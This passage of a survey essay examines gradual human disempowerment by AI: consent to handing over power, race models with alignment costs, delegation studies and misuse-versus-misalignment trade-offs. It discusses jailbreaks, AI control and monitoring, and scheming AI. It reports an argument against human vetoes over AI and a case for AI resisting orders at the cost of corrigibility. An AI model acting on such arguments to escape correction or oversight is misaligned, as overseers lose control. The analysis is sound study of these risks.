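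People could ask AI systems to warn them about this. One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects them to, because company directors and ministers don't want to lose power either, and would choose a different plan if an honest adviser told them that theirs would leave them powerless. Another participant in the discussion was less sure, and gave the example of Hugo Chávez. As president of Venezuela, Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would do harm, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. A good adviser can inform people who want to know, but many people avoid asking questions when they may dislike the answer.

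Consent also has to be free, which is harder to judge. A patient who picks an AI diagnosis because it is more accurate has chosen freely. A company may have less choice. One commenter imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. The first pays $5,000 to a human employee and $5,000 for five AI workers, while the second pays for ten AI workers. If an AI worker does as much as a person, the second company gets the output of ten workers and the first gets the output of six. Investors will prefer the second, and the first company's owners will have to copy it or close.

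David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this pressure would persist even if everybody wanted people to stay in charge. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that anyone who put a human surgeon in charge of an operation would look irresponsible. The hospital would be legally free to choose a human over an AI, but a manager who did so might lose their job and would be risking a patient's life.

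People often treat agreement under this kind of pressure as binding. A worker who accepts a dull job because the rent is due has still agreed to it. Agreement is less clearly binding when the pressure comes from a threat. One commenter compared the handover to the way British kings gave up their powers when Parliament asked politely, after other kings had resisted and been beheaded. If AI systems took over a few countries by force and the rest then surrendered peacefully, it would be misleading to say that the rest had consented, and the outcome would be closer to an AI takeover.

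People are also supposed to be able to withdraw their agreement. The agreement described in this argument fails that test almost by definition, since the fourth premise is that people can't take their authority back. That premise is more plausible for some decisions than for others. A hospital that dislikes its AI scheduler can probably go back to a human one within a month. A country whose tax office, courts and power stations all run on AI would find it much harder to go back, because each depends on the others.

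Loss of skill is part of the reason. One commenter in a later discussion argued that people who only review an AI's decisions will slowly lose the ability to make them. Current reviewers can judge difficult work because they once did similar work, but the next generation won't have that experience. Institutions also tend to delegate the most demanding decisions first, which are the ones that taught people judgement. The loss is hard to notice because the reviews can still sound competent, and nothing will expose the problem as long as the AI performs well. Keeping human experts in practice would seem like a waste of money until they were needed.

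This supports the fourth premise, but institutions already maintain skills that they hope never to use. Airlines, for example, make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. A ministry could train its engineers in the same way if it were willing to pay. The second premise implies that competitors who didn't pay would have an advantage, but a national electricity grid has few direct competitors and could probably afford the training.

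The hardest part of the question is who can agree on whose behalf. A chief executive can authorise an AI to run the company, and the shareholders can object, but the company's former employees and the people in its town who depended on their wages can't. A government can claim to speak for its citizens because they elected it, but not for people in other countries or people who aren't born yet. Elections also give a government authority for only a few years at a time, so it is doubtful that it could use that authority to transfer control permanently.

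Consent is therefore too strong a word for most of what the argument describes. A patient's choice of diagnosis may count as consent, but a whole society's gradual loss of control looks more like acquiescence, and Kaczynski's word "drift" is more accurate. The premises still hold if we take them to mean only that power can pass to AI without force. This matters because laws against hacking, coups and weapons would not prevent it.

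### Two teams and one condition

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a defender of the argument proposed a useful test of the second premise, a contest between two teams, each made up of people and AI systems. People are in charge of both teams at the start and decide whether to stay in charge for the next week. The team with more power at the end of the week survives.

The people in Team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in Team B tell theirs to do the same, but only if people are certain to stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, with no people in power.

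The condition can't help Team B, because Team A's AI is allowed to do everything Team B's AI is. But it might not hurt Team B much, just as a promise to stay under 200 kilometres an hour doesn't restrict a driver whose car can't go that fast. The contest therefore depends on how much power Team B loses by keeping people in charge.

A critic thought the answer was almost none, provided that someone had solved alignment. Team B's AI could build factories, make deals and gather resources exactly as Team A's did. It would only have to follow its owners' wishes about how to use the resources in the long run, and spend a tiny fraction of them on keeping people alive. Team B's people would slow it down if they approved every decision themselves, but they could instead let the AI decide and keep the right to the proceeds, as shareholders do now.

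The critic also disliked the rule that only one team survives, because it makes a tiny advantage decisive. The critic softened the rule by assuming that Team B was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is solved and keeping people in charge carries no disadvantage, Team B wins half the time.

If nobody has solved alignment, Team B has to stop and work on it. Suppose this takes a month and succeeds half the time. Team B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range, or a 2/6 chance. Halving this for the chance that the alignment work fails gives

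2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The chance that Team B wins with people still in charge has fallen from one in two to one in six. More careful work might not help. If Team B spent two months on it and raised its chance of success to 80%, it would be far enough ahead only one time in six, and its overall chance would fall to about 13%.

These numbers were guesses meant to show the structure of the problem. The critic argued that when people lose control in this example, the familiar dangers are responsible, because Team B failed to align its AI and Team A didn't care about keeping people in charge. If the critic is right, the consent argument describes how a race and an unsolved alignment problem could look to people who had agreed to every step, and doesn't identify a separate danger.

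### A cost paid once or for ever

The defender was not persuaded, and the critic traced their disagreement to how long the alignment tax would last. The critic thought Team B would face the tax only once, because AI that reliably wanted to keep people in charge would help make the next generation reliable too. The critic believed the defender expected the team to face it indefinitely.

In an invented example, two teams start with equal resources and would grow equally fast, except that Team B uses some of its resources to keep people in charge. The table shows how this affects Team B's share of their combined resources.

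| Cost to Team B | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, once | 47% | 47% |
| 1% every year | 47% | 43% |
| 10% every year | 26% | 4% |

A one-time cost barely matters, even if it is fairly large. A permanent cost can ruin Team B, but a small one would take a very long time to do so. The defender therefore needs the cost to be both permanent and substantial.

Keeping people alive would probably take only a small share of future output. According to one critic, feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output today. If output doubled every year and the cost of food stayed the same, people would need 1% of output in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third. Over all future years these shares would add up to about 2%, which is more like a single small payment than a permanent tax. Another commenter objected that most people want more than food, and that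 maintaining their current standard of living would take nearly all of today's output. Even that would become a small share if the economy grew enough, but people would first have to get through a period when supporting them still took a large share of output and AI could already do their jobs.

The cost of checking AI systems may be harder to reduce. The defender did not expect anyone to solve alignment perfectly, and thought there would always be ways to gain performance by giving up some safety. Even a perfectly aligned system would be a gamble for people who could not confirm that it was aligned. Good checks might be extremely expensive, and a company that skipped them would deploy its next system sooner.

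The defender imagined an AI that honestly tells its owners it can build a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor will let them win. The owners might say yes, especially if they expected to lose otherwise. If they accepted ten such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. They would probably have lost control, even though they understood and agreed to each gamble.

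Whether the tax is permanent therefore depends largely on whether checking gets cheaper. If a trustworthy AI can check its successor thoroughly, the critic is probably right. If each generation is harder to check than the last, the cost could grow as fast as the economy, and the defender's case becomes much stronger. Nobody has yet had to check a system far more intelligent than its checkers, so there is little direct evidence either way.

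Defenders of the argument have accepted part of the criticism. Duvenaud suggests that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem. He credits Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, with the point that AI systems aligned to one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem themselves. He also thinks that work on the risk of AI systems that behave well until they can turn on people is still underfunded, and that work on gradual disempowerment is much less ready to make use of more money. Even so, he has put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%.

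The critic claims only that some people will stay in charge if alignment goes well, and said that a typical person shouldn't find this comforting. Another participant later restated the claim as most people losing control while a few kept it. The participant feared that power would end up with one to three people, who would support everyone else through some kind of basic income. A rival country that spent that money on gaining power instead might then overtake theirs, so the contest between the two teams could start again between nations.

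For most people, the result could be much the same as a human takeover, but without a coup. The original claim that agreement is the main route to harm could therefore describe a path to rule by a few people, as the critic argues, or to rule by no people at all, as the defender argues. The critic's version needs weaker assumptions, because it holds even if AI is fully obedient and its owners look after their own interests.

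### The case for handing over power deliberately

Some people accept that AI will end up making most important decisions and think this could be good. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should aim for it. The utilitarian blogger who uses that pen name wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which also published Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers.

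The essay gives three reasons to expect AI to decide better than people. AI could be more virtuous, as Davidson also argued, because developers can train it to be good. It will probably be far more intelligent, and it could keep up with technological changes that come too fast for any human government.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the moral reason is especially important. Almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as keeping slaves or torturing prisoners, and ours would be a remarkable exception if it made no comparable mistakes. Good advice might not be enough to correct them. People who become convinced that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it, and people might also ignore an AI that told them to care about wild animals or digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers).

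The proposal comes with demanding conditions. Before giving AI most critical decisions, people should have strong evidence that it isn't scheming. The AI should be better than the best human philosophers at moral reasoning, hold stable preferences, and change its values only for good reasons. It should have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example by running a company. People should also go through a period of consulting AI about the most important decisions while still making those decisions themselves.

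This would be much closer to real consent than the drift Kaczynski described. People would know they were handing over power, have evidence about whom they were giving it to, and decide openly. Bentham's Bulldog also worries about the undirected version, in which companies let profit-seeking AI with no clear moral aims take control of most of the world's resources.

The two versions may be hard to separate, because meeting the conditions takes time. If delegating gives companies and countries an advantage, those that hand over decisions before the tests are finished will overtake those that wait. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project, or rules as strict as those for nuclear weapons, to control who can build such systems. But governments that could agree on this could probably also agree to keep people in charge for longer. A good handover therefore needs much of the cooperation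 that defenders of the consent argument expect to fail.

Handing over power would also leave people with less say in how the world is run. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that few people object that children can't vote. On this view, the quality of the decisions may be what matters, not who makes them. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe, which most people don't think about much. Future digital minds might outnumber people so heavily that the gain to them would outweigh the loss to voters.

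The last of these points depends on digital minds being conscious and on it being right to add up benefits across beings in this way. Someone who doubts either will see much less to gain from a handover. The comparison with elections also leaves out voters' power to remove their representatives, which is the main reason people accept being represented.

People who study the problem disagree about whether to hand control to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could itself be a serious mistake. Mowshowitz has yet to see a plan for handing over control that has much chance of avoiding human extinction. He would rather solve alignment first and then ask the aligned AI how people could stay in control. He thinks even this could fail if people had already taken irreversible steps.

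Bentham's Bulldog recognises the danger of an irreversible mistake, and says that an early handover should ideally include a legal way for people to take control back, similar to a constitutional convention. But Bentham's Bulldog argues against giving people a veto over a wise superintelligence, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

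A beginner can see afterwards that Carlsen was right about a chess move because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but people who disagreed with an AI about morality would have no such test. They couldn't tell whether the AI had understood something they had missed or its values had gone wrong without its examiners noticing. People would want to take back control mainly when they strongly disagreed with the AI, and those are the cases in which Bentham's Bulldog thinks they should usually trust it.

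## Evidence on how people and institutions delegate to AI

According to the consent argument, people will give AI authority one step at a time, without being forced, and will then be unable to take it back. Researchers can already observe the first part. They have studied how people use chatbots for private decisions, how people behave when a machine can cheat for them, and how often people accept wrong answers from AI. In a few cases, governments and armed forces have also relied on AI in decisions that affect many people.

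These studies help show why people hand decisions over to machines and whether they notice when the results are bad. None of them measures a permanent loss of control. The longest covers about a year, and none tested whether people could take decisions back after coming to depend on the machine.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

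The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't really their view. Or they might know what they think, but ask the chatbot to write their public comment to save time and submit something that misrepresents them.

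The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody valued, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret.

| What might be distorted | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
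| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

Claude models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

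Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

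In many of the worrying conversations, users asked for complete messages to send to a partner or ex-partner, and seem to have sent them unchanged. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs that users had acted against their own values, often regret over such a message. Sharma and colleagues report that these users said things such as "it wasn't me". In about 720 conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, which most of them kept. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Both counts are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

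### What users rewarded

The study also covered more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up to a higher share of interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm than of interactions overall. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only when users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, and in many of these cases they had already expressed regret.

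A user's satisfaction is hard to treat as informed consent, since the people with the most badly distorted beliefs were in no position to know it. But the ratings can't show that users preferred disempowering answers to better ones, because nobody offered them both. Some people may also like being told what to do, and Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone isn't always harmful.

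Competition for users gives companies a reason to train their models to maximise approval, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, which scores possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give the higher-scoring ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The share of disempowering answers changed little. So the pressure seen in users' ratings did not clearly carry over into this part of training, but the training did not correct it either.

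The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, especially from around June 2025. This could mean that people were delegating more, that they had become more open about their troubles, or that different people were leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, people may leave fewer complaints about those mistakes, so other interactions would make up more of the sample.

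Most of the delegation in the study is closer to consent than to a response to competitive pressure, because users asked for the advice and seldom pushed back. A minority had become dependent and consulted Claude before almost every action. Roughly a quarter of the heavily reliant users had nobody else to turn to, or had rejected the people they had. Most users could stop asking whenever they liked, although they couldn't take back messages they had already sent. Stopping would be harder for someone who had given up every other source of advice.

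Sharma and colleagues studied individuals, but they suggest how their findings could bear on the consent argument, which is about whole societies. In their account, people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, and the people in them no longer act on their own values, more and more of the economy's work could drift away from what anyone wants. They can't test this with their data because they looked at each conversation separately and did not follow anyone over time.

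### Cheating through a machine

People may also delegate tasks they would rather not do themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Over many rolls, honest reports average 3.5, while always reporting a six gives an average of 6.

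Some participants reported their own rolls, while others gave the job to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research, describes three ways of instructing it:

- Participants told the machine exactly which number to report for each roll.
- They trained it on the records of an earlier player, who had been honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
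- They set a seven-point dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

When people did the task themselves, 95% were honest. According to Disabled World, only 12–16% were honest when they used the dial. It reports that the whole project included 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants.

The dial and the training records both let people get dishonest results without spelling out a lie. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, whereas with the dial they can just turn it towards profit, even though lying is the only way to earn more in this game. The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than the presence of a machine. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the pattern held whether people chose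 to delegate or had to, so it can't be explained only by dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with people given similar instructions. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), machines were substantially more willing than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. This is a small-scale example of the worry that obedient AI could enable a coup by replacing officers who might refuse orders. Newer models may refuse more often, and developers can add specific safeguards against cheating. But better models would not change the other half of the finding, which concerns what people ask for when they can give vague instructions.

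Running a company is very different from playing a die game for small sums, but managers often give instructions that look more like the dial than the rules. A manager who tells an AI system to raise revenue from existing customers never has to decide whether to mislead them. If the system does mislead them, the customers have consented to neither the goal nor the method, while the manager has consented only to the goal and may prefer not to ask about the method.

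Participants in the experiments faced no competitor, did not depend on the machine, and could have chosen an honest setting. The results support the consent argument's premise that people hand over decisions without being forced to. They also suggest that the outcomes might stop serving other people partly because delegation weakens the scruples of the person giving the order and removes a subordinate who might object.

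### Accepting wrong answers

The participants in the die game usually got what they asked for. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what happens when the machine gives a wrong answer. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

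Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or careful thought. In one experiment, participants could consult an AI assistant designed to give some wrong answers. Metodo Viral's *Cognitive surrender in decision-making* reports that they accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning in about 73% of cases and rejected it in about 20%.

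The 73% figure overstates the harm, because many people get these puzzles wrong without an assistant. The change in accuracy is a better measure. According to Winsome Marketing, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the no-assistant baseline when the assistant was right and fell 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong.

We can use these two figures to work out when relying on the assistant improves accuracy. If it is right with probability *q*, and both effects stay the same size, using it changes a person's accuracy by 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above 37.5%. Even someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones would therefore do better with an assistant that was right only half the time than with no assistant. Surrender can thus be a sensible habit, which makes it more dangerous, because people have little reason to give it up as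 AI improves.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes the other two experiments. In one, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The other, with 450 participants, tested how money and immediate feedback affected performance. Incentives improved results, but Shaw and Nave found that a faulty assistant lowered accuracy under all these conditions. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking hard or were better at solving unfamiliar problems were more likely to reject them.

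These mistakes were plain errors that people freely accepted. The time limit mildly imitated competitive pressure, but people also deferred to the assistant without it. Participants could have ignored the assistant on the next puzzle, so the experiments show misplaced trust rather than dependence. The puzzles also had no serious consequences. In some jobs, a single mistake can outweigh the time saved on thousands of correct answers, so the average gain in accuracy is a poor guide to whether people in those jobs should rely on AI.

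### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to their questions.

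Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's reporting. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

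The analyst trusted the chatbot, but the officers who received the report trusted a familiar kind of document that they were used to treating as reliable. Nothing about the report's appearance revealed that a chatbot had supplied its main claim. Only the analyst knew that identifying the cargo had been delegated to the chatbot, so the officers can't have consented to it.

Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

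The operation could still be called off because people carried out the last steps, which took time. A faster, more automated crisis would remove that time. The check also seems to have depended more on those officials' judgment than on any rule. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

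According to CNN's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials say the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI in case it has to fight China. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. This competitive pressure fits the premise that rivals push one another into delegating to AI. But no public evidence shows that the analyst skipped a check because of China, and people in a hurry have always skipped checks. The incident is best described as an error that too many people accepted.

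Ynet says CNN presented the episode as a more immediate danger than AI "going out of control". This danger differs from misalignment, since the chatbot was not pursuing an aim of its own, and nobody was misusing it either. But one averted incident can't show which danger is larger.

In March, Defense One (2026) published a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them identify rare exceptions. If that happens, the military could slowly move from misplaced trust in AI to dependence on it, because fewer people would be able to catch false reports.

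People also make fatal mistakes when no chatbot is involved. In late February, in the same war, a US missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The military was reportedly using AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing the Los Angeles Times, that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from a human analyst and computer systems that did not share information. AI is now supposed to close those gaps. A system that reliably found such notes could save lives, so human error can be a good reason to delegate more.

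That strike was irreversible, whereas officials called off the boarding in time. But even an irreversible act doesn't mean that control is permanently lost. The military can still change how it picks targets after a disaster, and the consent argument is about institutions that can no longer make such changes.

### Albania's AI minister

Nobody announced the delegation in the case of the ship's cargo, whereas Albania made a very public announcement with much less delegation behind it. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He said it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. News reports around the world called Diella the first AI minister.

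Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Its promotion did not give it a minister's legal powers, because Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to serve in parliament to become ministers. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human still held the office's authority and would have to answer for its decisions.

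Rama planned to move decisions about tenders to Diella in stages. This resembles the gradual handover in the consent argument, except that the government announced it in advance. The government did not explain at the time how people would supervise the system or stop someone from manipulating it. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

Rama's stated reason was corruption rather than competition. He claimed that AI would judge bids better than officials because nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. That is the consent argument's first premise, and it may be true of the system itself. But somebody has to choose the criteria, supply the data and maintain the software, and a company that wants a contract could bribe that person instead. An obedient system would then favour the company in every tender while people believed it was incorruptible.

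The appointment shows that a government was willing to delegate to AI, and perhaps that an elected leader consented on his voters' behalf. It does not show that the government depends on the system. Rama or a successor could drop the virtual minister without having to replace it, because officials had been running tenders all along. Reversing the appointment would be harder once Diella had judged bids for ten years and those officials had retired. How often officials overrule the system, and whether they can still assess a bid without it, would be better signs that this point is near than the title of minister.

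## Measures that reduce one danger and may raise the other

A procurement system like Diella would have to follow its instructions reliably to judge bids fairly. That reliability would also help a corrupt official who had changed the instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that with AGI this problem could become catastrophic. A misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, while an aligned one could help whoever controls it do the same.

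One argument is that nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI system that ignores instructions. A general planning a coup, for example, needs AI that will serve him for months and adjust when the plan changes. Without any alignment work, catastrophic misuse might often be practically impossible, so researchers who make AI controllable also supply something a usurper needs.

The ranking of the dangers affects what people should do when a measure reduces one danger but raises the other. Suppose a new training method would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a human takeover by 4. Ines, the adviser who ranked the dangers by likelihood, would oppose it because it raises the overall chance of a takeover. Tom, who ranked them by severity, would support it if he thought an AI takeover was more than a third worse than a human one. If the method lowered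 both chances, both could support it without agreeing on which danger was greater.

### How alignment techniques affect misuse

Developers train most chatbots with feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the first. In *constitutional AI*, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. In both cases, developers usually want a system that is helpful, honest and harmless.

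Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a model's helpfulness and honesty make it easier to misuse. A model that tries to give a complete and accurate answer about a nerve agent is more dangerous than one that rambles or makes things up. Training a model to be harmless works against this, but users can get around that training with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Anyone able to train the model further can also remove the safeguards cheaply. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its training method could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

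In *representation engineering*, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with a quality such as honesty, and then insert those patterns to make the model more honest. They can make it less honest in the same way. The technique requires access to the model's internal workings, so for most commercial models only the developer can use it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by developers the most straightforward route to catastrophe. A company's engineers could retrain a well-behaved system to serve themselves, or a government could force them to retrain it. They would use the same techniques that had made it well behaved.

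*Robustness* research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It looks more promising because it would make jailbreaks harder without giving anyone a new way to choose the system's goals. But a perfectly robust system with bad goals would be hard to redirect.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see promise in *AI control*, methods for keeping a system safe even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. For example, the software OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning can catch an agent breaking into another company without making the agent more obedient. It offers less protection against the company's own leaders, who can exempt a project from monitoring.

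This assessment is based on how the techniques work and on what users had managed to do to chatbots by 2025. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ran no experiments, and they call the matter speculative. Getting a chatbot to give one forbidden answer is much easier than getting an army's AI to help with every step of a coup. Their case is therefore stronger for developers, who can change the whole system, than for ordinary users.

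### Why the conflict is not inevitable

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want, including helping them dominate other people if they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. If its goals reflected the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be no excluded group for it to sacrifice.

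This shows that the conflict is avoidable in principle, but not how an engineer could avoid it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that it also gives little protection if somebody can later retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

They also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system's goals match people's goals now, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the goals keep matching as people change their minds. Suppose engineers train a grid controller to share electricity fairly between cities and give it no tendency to adopt new goals. A president who later wanted to punish his opponents would find it hard to turn the controller against them. But the engineers would also find it hard to update the controller if the country's needs changed, and it could become misaligned even though its goals had stayed the same.

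Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but still be too unreliable to use in a coup. Another might obey well enough to help someone build one terrible weapon, yet remain likely to act against its developers.

Making AI less able to act on its own involves a similar trade-off. A system that pursues no goals independently is less likely to seek power, but it also can't decide to resist someone who misuses it.

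Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend giving up on alignment, because a lower risk of misalignment may be worth a higher risk of misuse. They want developers to test systems for misuse by their own designers as well as by customers, and they put much of their hope in measures aimed at people and companies. Slowing an AI race, requiring outside risk assessments before release and making developers liable for harm could each reduce one danger without increasing the other.

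Liability and outside assessments can probably reduce one danger without raising the other. Measures that give one authority power over every developer are harder to judge, because that authority could abuse that power.

### Four choices compared

The table below gives judgements of how four much-discussed choices compare with the situation in 2026, when several private companies compete to build the best models. A single central project has two rows because a national and an international one would have different effects.

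| Measure | Misalignment | Racing | Concentrated power | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Could go either way | Less at home, more abroad | Much more | Harder to reverse |
| One international project | Probably less | Less, if the main rivals join | More | Harder to reverse |
| Openly released models | More | Could go either way | Less | Faster, but easier to change supplier |
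| Systems that refuse unlawful orders | Possibly more | Little effect | Less | Slightly more |
| Verified slowdown | Less | Less, if the main rivals join | Could go either way | Slower |

**One central project.** A national project would end the race between a country's own companies but intensify its rivalry with other states, so it might or might not leave more time for testing. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate an American national project as low-risk for misuse by rogue actors, because it could keep dangerous models from spreading, but high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt.

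A national project would also remove the rival companies that might have found a secret loyalty in its systems. It would make delegation to AI harder to reverse, because ministries and hospitals that disliked the project's AI would have no other supplier.

If the United States and China both joined an international AI project, neither would have to beat the other. Each would have a strong motive to search the shared systems for loyalties to its partner. But one organisation would still hold the best AI, and countries outside it might have no say. A member that suspected another of secretly copying the work would have a reason to start its own secret project.

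A developer releases a model openly by publishing its *weights*, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. If the model later turns out to be misaligned, the developer can't recall it. OpenAI could quarantine the model behind the Hugging Face break-in because it ran on OpenAI's own computers. But open release helps small safety teams, who can study a model's internal workings without a company's permission.

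Its effect on racing is hard to predict. Rivals who can copy the best model catch up at once, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. But there is also less to gain from winning if everyone ends up with much the same system.

Open release spreads power, but unevenly, because running the largest models takes expensive chips. Cheap models would also encourage people to delegate more to AI, but a country could run its electricity grid with a model on its own computers, avoiding the dependence on an American firm that Garzón feared.

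The table has no column for terrorism, the main objection to open release. Barnett and Scher expect open models to drastically increase the danger from malicious groups. Some propose investing heavily in defensive technology instead of restricting models. Barnett and Scher doubt this would be enough, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

**Systems that refuse unlawful orders.** A system that refuses unlawful orders would decline if the president in the power grid example told it to black out the opposition's cities. This would restore some of the protection that the Soviet officers provided in 1991. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed.

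An AI system that can resist a president could also resist the engineers who want to correct its mistakes. Safety researchers often want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction, but a fully corrigible system would accept a usurper's corrections too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI system's tendency to protect its own goals, normally a warning sign, might make some misuse harder.

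One compromise would be to train systems to decline unlawful orders but never to resist being switched off or retrained. A usurper could then retrain them, but if the law required several independent people to approve any retraining, he would again need other people's cooperation.

If AI systems are to refuse unlawful orders, somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful. Even courts can disagree, as two American courts did less than a month apart in the dispute over Anthropic's supply chain label. A system that judged such a case itself would be making a decision that people had left to judges, so this measure delegates slightly more to AI. It would work best for flagrant cases, such as an order to fire on a parliament. A developer that adopted it could also lose government contracts.

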